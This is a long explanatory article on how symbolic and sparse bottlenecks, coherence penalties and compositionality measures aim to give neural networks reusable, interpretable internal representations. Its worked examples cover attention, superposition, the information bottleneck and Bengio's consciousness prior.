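# Symbolic and Sparse Bottlenecks for Coherent Representations in Neural Networks

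## What a bottleneck is and what it is meant to fix

A bottleneck is a point in a neural network that limits how much information passes through, or what kind. Researchers build symbolic and sparse bottlenecks in the hope that a network will represent its inputs with a modest set of reusable parts, as sentences reuse words, rather than with long lists of numbers in which no part has a consistent meaning. The idea comes from a debate in cognitive science about whether neural networks can think in symbols, and its mathematics comes from information theory. Most of these networks are transformers, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

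### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a vector (an ordered list of numbers), multiplies it by a table of weights, usually applies a nonlinear function, and outputs a new vector. One common nonlinear function, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the vectors change with every input. The vector computed for an input at a given layer is the input's representation, or activation, at that layer. Each number in that vector is the value of a unit, or neuron.

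A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, write the work of one layer as two additions:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h stands for the vectors at all positions. Attn is attention, which moves information between positions, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that transforms each position separately. Both steps add to h rather than replacing it, so the vector at a position is always the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. This running sum is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is the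 only way layers affect one another. What one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer adds its negative.

The residual stream is already a narrow channel. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, but a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions a hundred to one, and as many neurons will read from it in later layers. They call such vectors "bottleneck activations" and expect them to be unusually hard to interpret. Narrowness alone therefore does not produce tidy representations, and may well produce untidy ones.

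### Attention on three tokens

For every position, an attention layer multiplies the residual vector by three learned matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. It compares queries with keys to find out how much of each value to pass on. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, gives the formula:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

The product QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. Dividing these scores by √d_k, where d_k is the number of entries in a key, keeps them from becoming very large when the vectors have many entries. At very large scores, softmax has extremely small gradients and training stalls. Softmax raises e to the power of each scaled score and divides by the total, so that the weights are positive and sum to one.

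This example uses invented numbers to compute the output at "she" for the tokens "Mary", "sings" and "she". The query for "she" is (2, 0, 1, 0). Each key has four entries, so √d_k is 2.

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by 2 | Weight after softmax | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | (1, 0, 2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (4, 0) |
| sings | (0, 3, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 2) |
| she | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (1, 1) |

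The output is the weighted sum of the values, about (2.9, 0.4), and most of it comes from "Mary". A final matrix maps this result to the width of the residual stream, and the layer adds it to the vector at "she". Real layers run many such heads in parallel, each often 64 or 128 numbers wide. Elhage and colleagues stress that a head has two separable functions. Queries and keys determine which positions information comes from, while the value and output matrices determine what information moves. Several designs in later sections change only one of these functions.

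### Coherence and three ways of losing it

Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that is identifiable across contexts. It doesn't need to have a human name. A representation is coherent when each concept has one code that means the same thing wherever the network uses it. A representation can fail to be coherent in three ways.

A network may scatter one concept over unrelated units. Researchers have found a single direction in the residual stream that pushes a language model towards or away from refusing a request. Barez and colleagues warn that this direction need not be the whole of "refusal", since other structures in other layers may also carry it, in which case editing one would leave the rest in place. Spreading a feature across neurons is not a problem in itself, because the feature can still have a single code, which is a direction rather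 than a neuron. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two features that each sit on their own neuron. If both features are rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but the two directions remain at right angles and rotating them back restores the original arrangement.

A concept may also have different codes in different contexts. Conklin (2025), in *Information Structure in Mappings*, calls this one-to-many mapping "variation" and gives the extreme example of a language with a separate word for a dog depending on what it holds in its mouth. Such a language is very precise, but it has no word for a dog holding something new, such as a smartphone. Conklin still considers some variation useful, as with the English words "dog", "pup" and "mutt". Conklin also found that larger language models are less regular word by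 word but more regular with respect to context, and that this contextual regularity predicts their performance. Coherence is therefore better understood as keeping a common core across contexts than as producing an identical vector every time.

Finally, several concepts may share one unit. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds strongly to two distinct concepts and changing its activation alters behavior connected with both. Reading such a neuron mixes the two concepts, and editing it affects both. Rotation can cause this harmlessly, as in the 45-degree example, but superposition is a more serious cause.

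### Superposition

In superposition, a network stores more features than a vector has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses colors to illustrate why features overlap. In two dimensions, red can be (1, 0) and blue (0, 1), but then a third color has no axis of its own.

The smallest case, from Shi and colleagues, puts two features into a single number. Each feature is either 0 or 1, and each is active independently with probability p. The network stores h = f₁ − f₂, and a decoder takes the positive part of h as the first feature and the negative part as the second. The decoder fails only when both features are active, because they cancel to zero. When p is 0.01, that happens once in ten thousand inputs. If the number stored only one feature and the decoder always guessed zero for the other, it would be wrong once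 in a hundred inputs. The decoder has to be nonlinear, because a purely linear one never accounts for more than half the variance of either feature, however rare they are.

Three features fit into two dimensions in a similar way, at angles of 120 degrees. If one is active, ReLU removes the negative readings for the other two, and recovery is exact. If all three are equally active, their vectors sum to zero, and no decoder can distinguish this case from one in which none is active. Overlapping codes therefore cause little error as long as features rarely occur together. One would expect them to cause the most error in compositional use, which puts familiar parts into new combinations.

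It is less certain how much superposition occurs in large models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) traces the idea to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, and points to toy networks as proof that superposition occurs in at least some situations. Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for large language models, partly because polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that rare features are the natural candidates for packing, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. Researchers can try to undo the packing after training, as sparse autoencoders do, or design the network so that it happens less.

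### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

The worry about codes that change with context long predates the transformer. Its classic statement is Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), which contrasts "Classical" theories, in which the mind operates on structured symbols, with "Connectionist" theories, in which it is a network of simple units.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's premise is that thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. A traveler memorizing a phrase book, by contrast, can learn one entry without knowing the next. Fodor and Pylyshyn extend the point to animals, betting that few can learn to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle but can never learn the reverse. The natural explanation is that the two thoughts in each pair have the same parts, arranged differently. They must also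 assume that a part makes approximately the same contribution to meaning in every expression that contains it, which they call the principle of compositionality. For example, if turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, it follows that turtles are slower than Ferraris only if "slower than" is the same relation throughout.

They then look at how a network might represent John loving the girl. One proposal of the period used a set of active units: John-agent, loves, the-girl-patient. If these units are atomic, John-agent is no more closely related to John-patient than to "has-a-handle", and a network with the first unit may lack the second. This is the context failure in a pure form. One person has two unrelated codes, so nothing the network learns about John as lover carries over to John as beloved.

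Fodor and Pylyshyn grant that a network can implement a symbol system. They object that a network that infers P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q" is just as easy to wire as one that makes both inferences. Human minds do not seem to have such gaps, and a theory that treats this as luck does not explain it.

In the best-known reply, as Conklin recounts, Paul Smolensky showed in 1990 that vectors can represent symbol structures without losing anything, using a method called tensor product representation. Vectors and symbols are therefore compatible, and the dispute has since moved to whether training will arrive at such a representation. As *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025) points out, contradicting the 1988 argument would take a training method that reliably produces systematic networks, not just one such network. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni had proposed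 such a method in 2023, training a transformer on a long series of small artificial grammars so that it learned to pick up new rules from a few examples. When Woydt and colleagues re-examined it, they found that, ignoring labels, 179 of the 200 validation episodes used combinations of operations that had already occurred among the 100,000 training episodes. On the worst episode, the model answered 41% of queries correctly, often confusing the word for "twice" with the word for "thrice".

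Those figures come from one transformer trained on toy grammars, and they do not settle what much larger models can do. Conklin thinks failures of this kind prove less than people suppose, because the same networks generalize to tens of thousands of new sentences from their training distribution, which also needs explaining. In *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*, Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023) accept that large language models can match college students on various analogy problems, but object that the models need far more text than any person meets in a lifetime. On that view, the case for a bottleneck is that it might make systematic behavior the default and let networks learn it from little data.

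### What counts as a symbol

"Symbol" needs a definition that one can apply to a vector. Three criteria do most of the work.

- A symbol has a discrete identity. A code either is that symbol or is not, with nothing in between.
- It is independent of sensory detail. The code for "dog" does not vary with the breed or the lighting.
- It can fill several structural roles, so that John may be the one who loves or the one who is loved.

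The unit John-agent meets the first two but fails the third. Binding is linking a symbol to a role, or a role to whatever fills it on a given occasion. A system that binds freely can have one code for John and another for "agent" and combine them as needed.

Discreteness has drawbacks. *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation* (Yang, 2026), a theoretical paper about the brain, contrasts continuous and discrete codes. A continuous code interpolates, so an animal that has met predators moving at 10 and 20 km/h can judge one moving at 15 km/h with little extra effort. The code's errors are small and graded, but it is reliable only within the range of past experience. Discrete symbols are portable and extrapolate beyond that range, but they have lower bandwidth and fail completely when they fail. Yang presents the contrast as an idealization, and most of the devices in later sections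 fall between the two.

Coherence and compositionality are also distinct. A compositional representation builds the whole from parts by rules. A system with one fixed vector for every whole sentence would be coherent about sentences but not compositional. Conklin argues that compositionality is a yes-or-no property, since a system either combines parts somewhere or does not, and that people who speak of degrees of compositionality usually mean how regular the combining is.

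### The information bottleneck

Information theory supplies a formal account of what it means to pass on only what matters. Let X be the input, Y the target to predict, and Z the representation computed from X. Mutual information, written I(A;B), measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. The information bottleneck objective, as Webb and colleagues state it, is:

minimize I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y)

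The first term is the information Z keeps about the input X, and minimizing it favors discarding detail. The second is the information Z carries about the target Y, which has a minus sign, so minimizing the objective favors keeping it. The coefficient β sets the relative weight of the two terms. Z is sufficient if it contains all the information X provides about Y, and minimal-sufficient if it also contains nothing irrelevant to Y.

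Suppose that X is a red or blue square or circle, all four equally likely, and that Y is the shape. The objective scores Z by its information about Y minus β times its information about X. A Z that copies the input keeps 2 bits about X and 1 bit about Y, so it scores 1 − 2β. A Z that records only the shape keeps 1 bit about each and scores 1 − β, which is higher for every positive β. A Z that records nothing scores 0. The shape-only code therefore scores highest when β is between 0 and 1, and recording nothing scores highest when β exceeds 1.

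There are two obstacles to using this objective directly. Webb and colleagues note that finding a minimal-sufficient Z from data is very hard for high-dimensional inputs such as images, so they build the restriction into the architecture. The second obstacle matters more for coherence. Mutual information depends on what can be recovered from Z, not on how Z is arranged, so scrambling a code reversibly leaves the score unchanged. A network could therefore satisfy the objective perfectly even if all its units were polysemantic. Symbolic and sparse bottlenecks add constraints on the form of Z, which the objective lacks.

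### Five things a bottleneck can restrict

Designs that share the name "bottleneck" restrict quite different things.

| What the design restricts | What still passes | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| How many items pass | A few objects or variables, each with all its features | Each item's vector may be tangled inside |
| Whether features or only relations pass | Comparisons such as "same" or "larger" | Tasks that depend on the objects' own features |
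| Whether values are continuous | Entries from a codebook, a learned list of vectors | An entry may still mix several concepts |
| Whether units carry names | Scores for concepts that people chose beforehand | Concepts nobody listed, and information beyond the label |
| How many connections exist | Any value, along a small number of nonzero weights | The values remain continuous and unnamed |

A network can combine several of these. Barez and colleagues mainly distinguish named concepts, which they call a semantic constraint, from structural constraints such as sparsity. Named concepts suit cases where people already know what to look for, but accuracy falls when the list omits something relevant. Structural constraints let the network form features nobody anticipated. They also reduce accuracy, although Barez and colleagues think larger models can recover it.

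### Why ordinary attention is not enough

Attention restricts information too little to be the kind of bottleneck required, even though it selects among positions. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so every position a head can attend to contributes something. The result is added to the position's previous vector in the residual stream rather than replacing it. Each position also has its own query, so the layer outputs as many full-width vectors as it receives.

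The content of the values is the larger problem. In self-attention, as Webb and colleagues point out, queries, keys and values all come from the same object vectors, so the output also contains information about the objects themselves. Suppose we replace "Mary" with "Anna" in the three-token example. Anna has the same key, since "she" could refer to either name, but her value is (0, 4) instead of (4, 0). The weights remain 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24 because the relation between the pronoun and the name is the same, but the output moves from about (2.9, 0.4) to about (0.2, 3.1). Later layers therefore receive a different vector for an identical relation, and nothing in the architecture prevents training from producing a rule that works for Mary and fails for Anna. If the values were fixed vectors that depended only on position, the two outputs would be equal.

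## How coherence and compositionality are measured

Two networks can give the same output for every possible input and still differ greatly inside, so test scores cannot distinguish them. Researchers have therefore tried to measure directly how orderly a network's internal representations are, and different measures give high scores to different kinds of order.

### One picture, two networks

The clearest demonstration uses small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and its distance from the center and outputs the pixel's color. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, took three such networks from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. Visitors saw 15 images at a time and picked the ones they liked, and an evolutionary algorithm mutated the networks that drew them, sometimes adding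 neurons or connections. The process had no target image, and one lineage produced a picture of a skull.

Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network as an ordinary layered network that performs the same computation. They then trained the same architecture from new random weights to copy the skull, using stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error. After 100,000 steps, its copy was effectively identical. Because the only input is a position, one can draw each hidden neuron's activation as an image and see the whole representation at once.

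The evolved network builds the skull from 24 distinct patterns. Left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Different neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The SGD network has a patchwork of high-frequency patterns, and the two halves of the skull become symmetric only at the output, after 12 layers.

Kumar and colleagues next varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved skull network, one weight opens and closes the mouth and another makes the skull wink. In the SGD network, every weight they varied distorted the skull meaninglessly, usually breaking its symmetry. In the evolved apple network, one weight swings the stem around the top of the fruit and changes nothing else, whereas in the SGD version the stem changes along with the apple's size. The paper shows hand-picked examples of both kinds of network at their best, but the full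 set of sweeps is public.

Kumar and colleagues call the SGD pattern a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate pieces of the network do the same job in different contexts, and entangled because properties that ought to vary independently affect one another. The opposite is a unified factored representation. They hypothesize that training towards a fixed objective, typically by SGD, tends to produce fractured entangled representations.

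Kumar and colleagues tested whether the SGD network was just as orderly as the evolved one along directions that don't line up with single neurons. They replotted its activations along their principal components, the directions of greatest variation, and found only slightly more order. They also varied weights along random directions, which should remove any advantage from the choice of axes. The evolved skull still changed in meaningful ways, while the SGD skull still lost its shape. Networks that used only ReLU showed the same disorder.

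This is good evidence that identical outputs do not imply similar internals, but weaker evidence about the cause. The judgments of order are mostly visual and cover three images. Each image was also originally produced by a compact evolved network, which favors that network in the comparison. Kumar and colleagues mainly emphasize the sequence of discovery. The skull's ancestors became symmetric between iterations 20 and 36, long before they looked like a skull. They also cite a 2011 experiment in which the same kind of evolutionary algorithm produced bloated networks when given Picbreeder images as fixed goals, so the fixed goal may matter more than gradient descent.

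### Does the skull stand for a language model?

Kumar and colleagues treat the picture as a small-scale analogue of everything a large model can do, because it shows the network's response to every input. They infer that a language model could answer a huge range of questions well and still hold many disconnected versions of one skill. They expect this fragmentation to hurt most where training data are scarce, including at the frontiers of research, and to make further learning harder.

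Kumar and colleagues' behavioral evidence is suggestive but dated. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but failed all three trials of the same sum with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 gets both right. The researchers note that GPT-4 could now have one procedure for counting, or just more fragments covering more cases. That is a fair point, but it also means that only evidence from inside the model, and not better outputs, could count against their hypothesis.

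The main objection is that a network drawing one skull has little reason to reuse anything, because it never has to draw a second and can represent the two halves separately without any disadvantage. A language model has limited capacity and has to do addition in many settings, so it should benefit from a shared procedure. Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, make a version of this argument: when many data sources share a mechanism, storing it once takes fewer dimensions and loses no predictive accuracy. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might unify the representation, but leave the experiment to others. They also note that transformers share weights in ways their small networks do not.

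Later work has weakened the hypothesis even for small networks. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent finds compositional solutions to the Picbreeder task, but only within a narrow range of depth and connectivity. In *Are UFOs Real?*, a follow-up that shares two authors with the original study, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) changed the training objective. They added a second network to compress each neuron's pattern over all 65,536 pixels into two numbers and reconstruct the pattern from them. They trained the drawing network both to draw the butterfly and to keep its patterns easy to reconstruct. It drew nearly the same butterfly with visibly more regular internals. Disorder therefore looks like a common result of one training method, and changing the method can reduce it. How common disorder is in language models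 remains open.

### Coherence as a match between two shapes

Looking at pictures of neurons does not work as a way to judge coherence in most networks, so *Learning Coherent Representations* (Gaukstad, Vaupel and colleagues, ICML 2026) proposes a numerical measure. It takes as its example the brain's head-direction cells, each of which fires when an animal faces within one continuous range of directions. A feature that fired for north and south-east but not for the directions in between would be much harder to interpret.

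The definition starts from a table M with one row per input, one column per feature and no negative entries. Each row r_i is the network's code for an input, and each column c_j is a feature's response to all the inputs. For input i, feature j gets the weight

w_ij = M_ij² / Σ_k M_ik²

so the most active features count most. Let φ_i be the weighted average of the columns. The spread of input i is then

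Var(i) = Σ_j w_ij ‖c_j − φ_i‖²

An input's spread is small when the features active on it respond to similar inputs in general. A feature's spread, given by the same formula with rows and columns exchanged, is small when the feature responds to inputs that have similar codes. Gaukstad and colleagues call a table of inputs and features local if every row and column has a small spread. They add a covering condition, which requires each input to be close to the average input of the features active on it, and each feature to be close to the average feature of the inputs that activate it. A table is ε-coherent if none of these spreads or distances exceeds ε for any row or column, so one bad feature can worsen the whole table's score.

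If the table is ε-coherent and the averaging steps never stretch distances, the theorem guarantees that the inputs' codes and the features, treated as two sets of points, have the same large-scale shape and differ only at scales below √ε. To compare their shapes, one joins any two points in the same set that are closer than some distance, then tracks how clusters merge and loops appear and close as that distance grows. If the codes form a circle, the features must form one too, with each feature covering an arc.

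Gaukstad and colleagues turned the definition into a training penalty and tested it on autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then rebuild it. One dataset contained points on two separate circles, and another contained a handwritten 6 rotated to 72 angles. They compared the penalty with plain training and with an L1 penalty, which makes activations sparse by pushing them towards zero. In the table, a feature is "tuned" if its activity concentrates around one angle.

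| Measure | Plain | Sparsity penalty | Coherence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circles: tuned features | 43% | 52% | 100% |
| Two circles: features mostly on one circle | 0% | 1% | 90% |
| Two circles: spread (lower is better) | 0.53 | 4.62 | 0.14 |
| Rotated 6: tuned features | 44% | 63% | 100% |
| Rotated 6: spread (lower is better) | 1.11 | 3.67 | 0.15 |

Reconstruction error hardly changed. The results for the 6 are averages over five runs, while those for the circles come from one. The spread was several times worse with the sparsity penalty than with plain training, even though the penalty tuned more features. Sparsity limits how many inputs a feature responds to, but not which ones, so a feature that responds to few inputs can still respond to unrelated ones.

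Gaukstad and colleagues measure distance in units of the average distance between points, so the guarantee at ε = 0.14 still allows the two shapes to differ at scales up to about 0.37 of that average. They also check the no-stretching assumption after training but do not enforce it. For the rotated 6, one of the two averaging steps slightly violated this assumption on about 4% of sampled pairs.

A more serious limit is that the theorem compares the network's codes with its features, and neither has to match the world. When Gaukstad and colleagues trained networks on rotated 3s and 7s together, all ten runs were coherent, with a spread near 0.16. Some runs kept the digits on separate circles, but others merged them into one, with features that tracked the angle well but did not distinguish a 3 from a 7. Adding the sparsity penalty reliably separated the digits but raised the error from 0.009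 to 0.014.

Gaukstad and colleagues also applied the penalty to the word vectors of a very small transformer with a vocabulary of 2,000 words. Claude Opus 4.7 judged an average of 88 of 256 features interpretable, compared with none when the vectors were only required to be non-negative. Word-prediction accuracy fell from 53.3% to 52.4%, and each pass through the data took about twice as long. Training could also lower the penalty in an unintended way, by splitting the vocabulary into two clusters and pushing them apart, so they had to sample small neighborhoods to prevent this. In one run, six different features were all labeled "two-digit numbers". This is perfectly coherent by this definition, since the features overlap like tiles, but it falls short of having one code for each concept.

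### Compositionality as compression

Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, ask how short a description of a representation can be. They use Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs something. Let Z be the vectors a network computes for a set of inputs. Suppose the shortest program for Z first writes each vector as a short "sentence" of discrete symbols, W, and then applies a function f that turns sentences into vectors, with corrections for any error. The compositionality of Z is

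C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z|W)

The numerator is the length of the whole description. The denominator is the length of what remains once the sentences are known, which is f and the corrections. A high score means that the vectors express a lot but a simple rule builds them from parts. W is whichever code makes the total shortest, so the researcher does not choose the symbols.

In an invented example, 100 objects each have one of four colors and one of four shapes, with all 16 combinations equally likely. Naming each object's color takes 2 bits and naming its shape takes another 2, so the sentences for all 100 objects take 400 bits. Each vector holds eight 10-bit numbers, or 80 bits. The example ignores small fixed overheads and assumes no errors need correcting.

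| How the network codes the objects | Sentences | f | Total | C(Z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same vector for every object | 0 | 80 | 80 | 1.00 |
| An unrelated vector for each combination | 400 | 1,280 | 1,680 | 1.31 |
| Shared codes, but red objects have their own shape codes | 400 | 480 | 880 | 1.83 |
| One code per color and one per shape | 400 | 320 | 720 | 2.25 |

With unrelated vectors, f is a lookup table of 16 entries at 80 bits each, or 1,280 bits. With shared codes, each color fills half the vector and each shape fills the other half, so f needs only eight entries of 40 bits, or 320 bits. The special codes for red objects add four more entries. This is the context failure that worried Fodor and Pylyshyn, and here it adds 160 bits. The difference between a lookup table and shared codes grows quickly as colors and shapes are added. With ten of each, the lookup table would need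 8,000 bits and the shared codes 800.

The score depends on the sample. With 200 objects, the sentences would take 800 bits while f stayed the same length, so shared codes would score 3.5 instead of 2.25. Scores are therefore comparable only for representations of the same inputs. Elmoznino and colleagues treat compositionality as a matter of degree, so in Conklin's terms their score measures regularity.

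Elmoznino and colleagues found that C(Z) matched intuition on artificial representations whose true description lengths they knew. It fell as a symbol's meaning depended more on its neighbors, and it rose as longer sentences described vectors of the same size. Topological similarity, a common alternative that measures whether similar sentences go with similar vectors, counterintuitively fell as sentences grew longer, and it was highest when the vocabulary had a single word.

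No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly. Elmoznino and colleagues suggest a way to estimate C(Z) for a trained network but did not try it. They measured an easier version, in which the sentences are given, by training a model to predict each vector from its sentence and counting the bits needed to encode its errors. They applied this to artificial agents that invent a language for describing objects. Ordinary training gave the minimum score of 1, which means that the sentences mapped to objects arbitrarily. The score rose when the experimenters periodically reset the agents and taught them the previous generation's language. For large language models, Conklin offers a more practical method that estimates entropy on parts of a vector, which makes it possible to compare models of different sizes.

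C(Z) also favors discrete parts. A code for a smoothly varying angle needs long corrections, so the circle of rotated 6s, which scores well on topological coherence, would score poorly on C(Z). Kumar and colleagues raise another doubt about compression. The shortest description of one skull might not include a separate control for the jaw, because the jaw never moves in the data.

### Held-out combinations

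In the most common test, researchers train a network on some combinations of familiar parts and test it on the rest, without examining its internals. Elmoznino and colleagues give the example of a vision model that has seen cows and beaches separately and must now handle a cow on a beach. The test is easy to run, works on any network and measures an ability people want networks to have. Much of the evidence for the relational designs in a later section comes from tests like this.

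Success is still only indirect evidence of shared codes, partly because it depends on what the experimenter holds out. In the color-and-shape example, if the test set contained only blue circles and green squares, a network with special shape codes for red objects could pass easily, and its score would not reveal the exception. The "new" test items may also not be very new, as Woydt and colleagues found when they checked Lake and Baroni's episodes. A large enough collection of narrow rules can also cover the test. Kumar and colleagues cite a transformer that was trained on moves in the board game Othello and came to encode the state of the board. Later analysis found that it did so with many local rules, including one that applies only when a move is made to one particular square and two particular neighboring squares are occupied.

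A low score on held-out data can also mislead, because regular structure may already be forming inside the network. Sheppard and colleagues trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, holding out some pairs of numbers. It learned the training pairs in under 1,000 steps, but its score on the held-out pairs stayed near zero for tens of thousands more, until it solved them at around step 79,000, a delay known as grokking. Plots of its neurons and attention weights showed faint versions of the final regular patterns well before the held-out score rose. When they added their penalty for irregular activations, the median run needed about a twelfth as many training steps. This supports a link between regular internals and generalization, at least on a small problem with a complete set of right answers.

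A more direct test is to change the representation and see what happens. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes fractured representations as a gap between two kinds of equivalence, since two representations can agree on all observed data but disagree once someone changes part of them. The weight sweeps on the skull test for that gap, and Christensen and colleagues do something similar with activations in language models that write code. They take the difference between a model's activations for two tasks, such as summing digits and multiplying them, and average it over several programming languages. They then add this average to the model's activations for the summing task in a language left out of the average. If the model writes a working program for multiplying digits, it must represent the task in largely the same way across languages.

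In three recent transformer-based models and one recurrent network, edits of this kind generally achieved most of the effect of edits taken from the target language. Separate edits for task and language also worked in combination, but combinations with a third edit, for recursion or iteration, succeeded much less often. Pythia, an older model with little training on code, showed no such effect. The experiment used only four tasks, all of which the models could already solve under the test conditions, and the three transformer-based models were the best performers in a screening of 26. The results are still direct evidence of reusable parts in large models, whereas the skull could not provide evidence for or against them.

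Intervention tests can also mislead when they edit the wrong positions in a model. Christensen and colleagues trained two toy transformers that predicted equally well, one with attention limited to eight tokens and one with unrestricted attention. Combined edits succeeded 99% of the time in the limited model and 9% of the time in the unrestricted one. However, the unrestricted model kept almost no task information at the positions they edited, and even with its own unedited prompt it succeeded only 8% of the time once they blocked access to the task description. Its low success rate may therefore reflect where they made the edits.

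## Attending to a few variables at a time

The coherence penalty of Gaukstad and colleagues acts directly on a network's activations. Yoshua Bengio had earlier proposed a less direct method, in which a network holds a great deal of information but reasons from only a few variables at a time. If variables have to be useful in such small groups, each should come to represent one thing.

### The consciousness prior

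A prior is an assumption that a designer builds into a network before training. *The Consciousness Prior* (Bengio, 2017) assumes that a few well-chosen variables are enough to make a true or useful statement about the world. "Consciousness" here means attention to information that is available for speech, reasoning and action; Bengio sets subjective experience aside. The proposal consists of three neural networks.

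- The encoder F computes a large state, h_t = F(s_t, h_{t−1}), from the current observation s_t and the previous large state. It summarizes everything the agent knows about its present situation.
- The selector C computes a very small state, c_t = C(h_t, c_{t−1}, z_t), by attending to a handful of elements of h_t, with the previous small state as context. The random noise z_t means that one situation can lead to different selections, which helps an agent explore plans or interpretations.
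- The verifier V computes a single number, V(h_t, c_{t−k}), for how well the small state from k steps ago agrees with the large state now. This could be the estimated probability that the earlier statement was true.

Suppose an agent watches someone let go of a ball. The large state covers the ball's color, the lighting, the furniture and much else. The small state might contain only the ball's position and the fact that nothing is holding it, which together imply that the ball will soon be on the floor. A second later, the verifier compares this prediction with the new large state. Training then improves the prediction and adjusts the encoder so that the few variables it selects support better predictions.

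An invented example shows why selecting only a few variables at a time should push each one towards a single meaning. Suppose the time a ball takes to fall depends on its height, and the network also tracks its brightness. One code stores height in one entry and brightness in another. A second code stores (height + brightness)/√2 and (height − brightness)/√2, which is the 45-degree rotation described earlier. Both codes score equally under the information bottleneck objective. If the selector can take only one entry, the first code still gives the height exactly. With the second code, if height and brightness are independent and have equal variance, the best linear guess from either entry accounts for only half the variance in height. The second code needs both entries to give the height exactly, which leaves less room for other facts.

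This argument has two gaps. Bengio lets the selector pick projections of h_t as well as single entries, so it can handle the rotated code by reading along a diagonal. This gap is harmless because each concept still has one direction. The more serious gap is that the limit applies to the number of entries, not the amount of information in them. One real number can encode several facts in its digits, and in most of the networks built since, each selected item is a whole vector.

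A selector trained only to make accurate predictions could attend to a wall, predict that the wall will still be there, and be right every time. Bengio therefore uses predictive value to train the encoder and the predictions, but not the selector's choice of what to attend to. He suggests training that choice with the agent's eventual reward, perhaps with a term that encourages diverse selections, but leaves the question open.

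Bengio also wanted variables to have names, like the keys in attention. Suppose the agent predicts that the ball will land on the floor, but it lands on a table. If one vector mixes the name "ball's position" with the value "floor", the verifier may fail to match the prediction with the ball because the value is wrong, and the network then learns nothing from its mistake. With a separate key, the verifier makes the match and detects the error. This is close to the earlier criterion that a symbol keep its identity whatever its role or value.

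### A sparse factor graph

The 2017 paper contains no experiments. Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, restated its idea as an assumption about how high-level concepts depend on one another. They assume that a sparse factor graph can represent the joint probability of these concepts. A factor graph breaks a joint probability into a product:

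P(x₁, …, x_n) ∝ f₁(S₁) · f₂(S₂) · … · f_m(S_m)

Each factor f_j is a function of a subset S_j of the variables and is larger for combinations of values that go together. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The graph is sparse if every factor links only a few variables.

Goyal and Bengio's main evidence is language. "If I drop the ball, it will fall on the ground" mentions very few variables but makes a strong prediction. By contrast, it is very difficult to find a rule that predicts one pixel well from three others. Sparsity therefore holds only when the world is described with the right variables, so assuming it could help a network find them.

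The following invented example has five yes-or-no variables and three factors.

| Factor | Variables it links | Some of its weights |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | Ball dropped, ball on floor | If dropped: on floor 99, elsewhere 1 |
| f₂ | Ball dropped, vase below, vase breaks | If dropped with a vase below: breaks 9, survives 1 |
| f₃ | Vase breaks, cat wakes | If it breaks: wakes 4, sleeps 1. If not: wakes 1, sleeps 4 |

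Suppose someone drops the ball above the vase. Factor f₂ gives a 90% chance that the vase breaks, and factor f₃ then gives a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 that the cat wakes. Neither step involves more than three variables, so a working memory with three places is enough, even though the conclusion depends on a chain of events. Using factors also saves more table entries as the number of variables grows. A full table for 20 yes-or-no variables has over a million entries, whereas 20 factors of three variables each need only 160 in total.

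Tables and chairs tend to appear together, but much research on separating the factors behind data assumes that they vary independently. Goyal and Bengio instead want sparse dependence, which keeps such links but limits how many variables each one involves. They also want the links to be reusable. "If John is hungry, he looks for food" should be one case of a rule about any hungry person, and one law of motion should apply to every ball. This is another case of binding, in which attention would choose which objects fill the places in a general rule.

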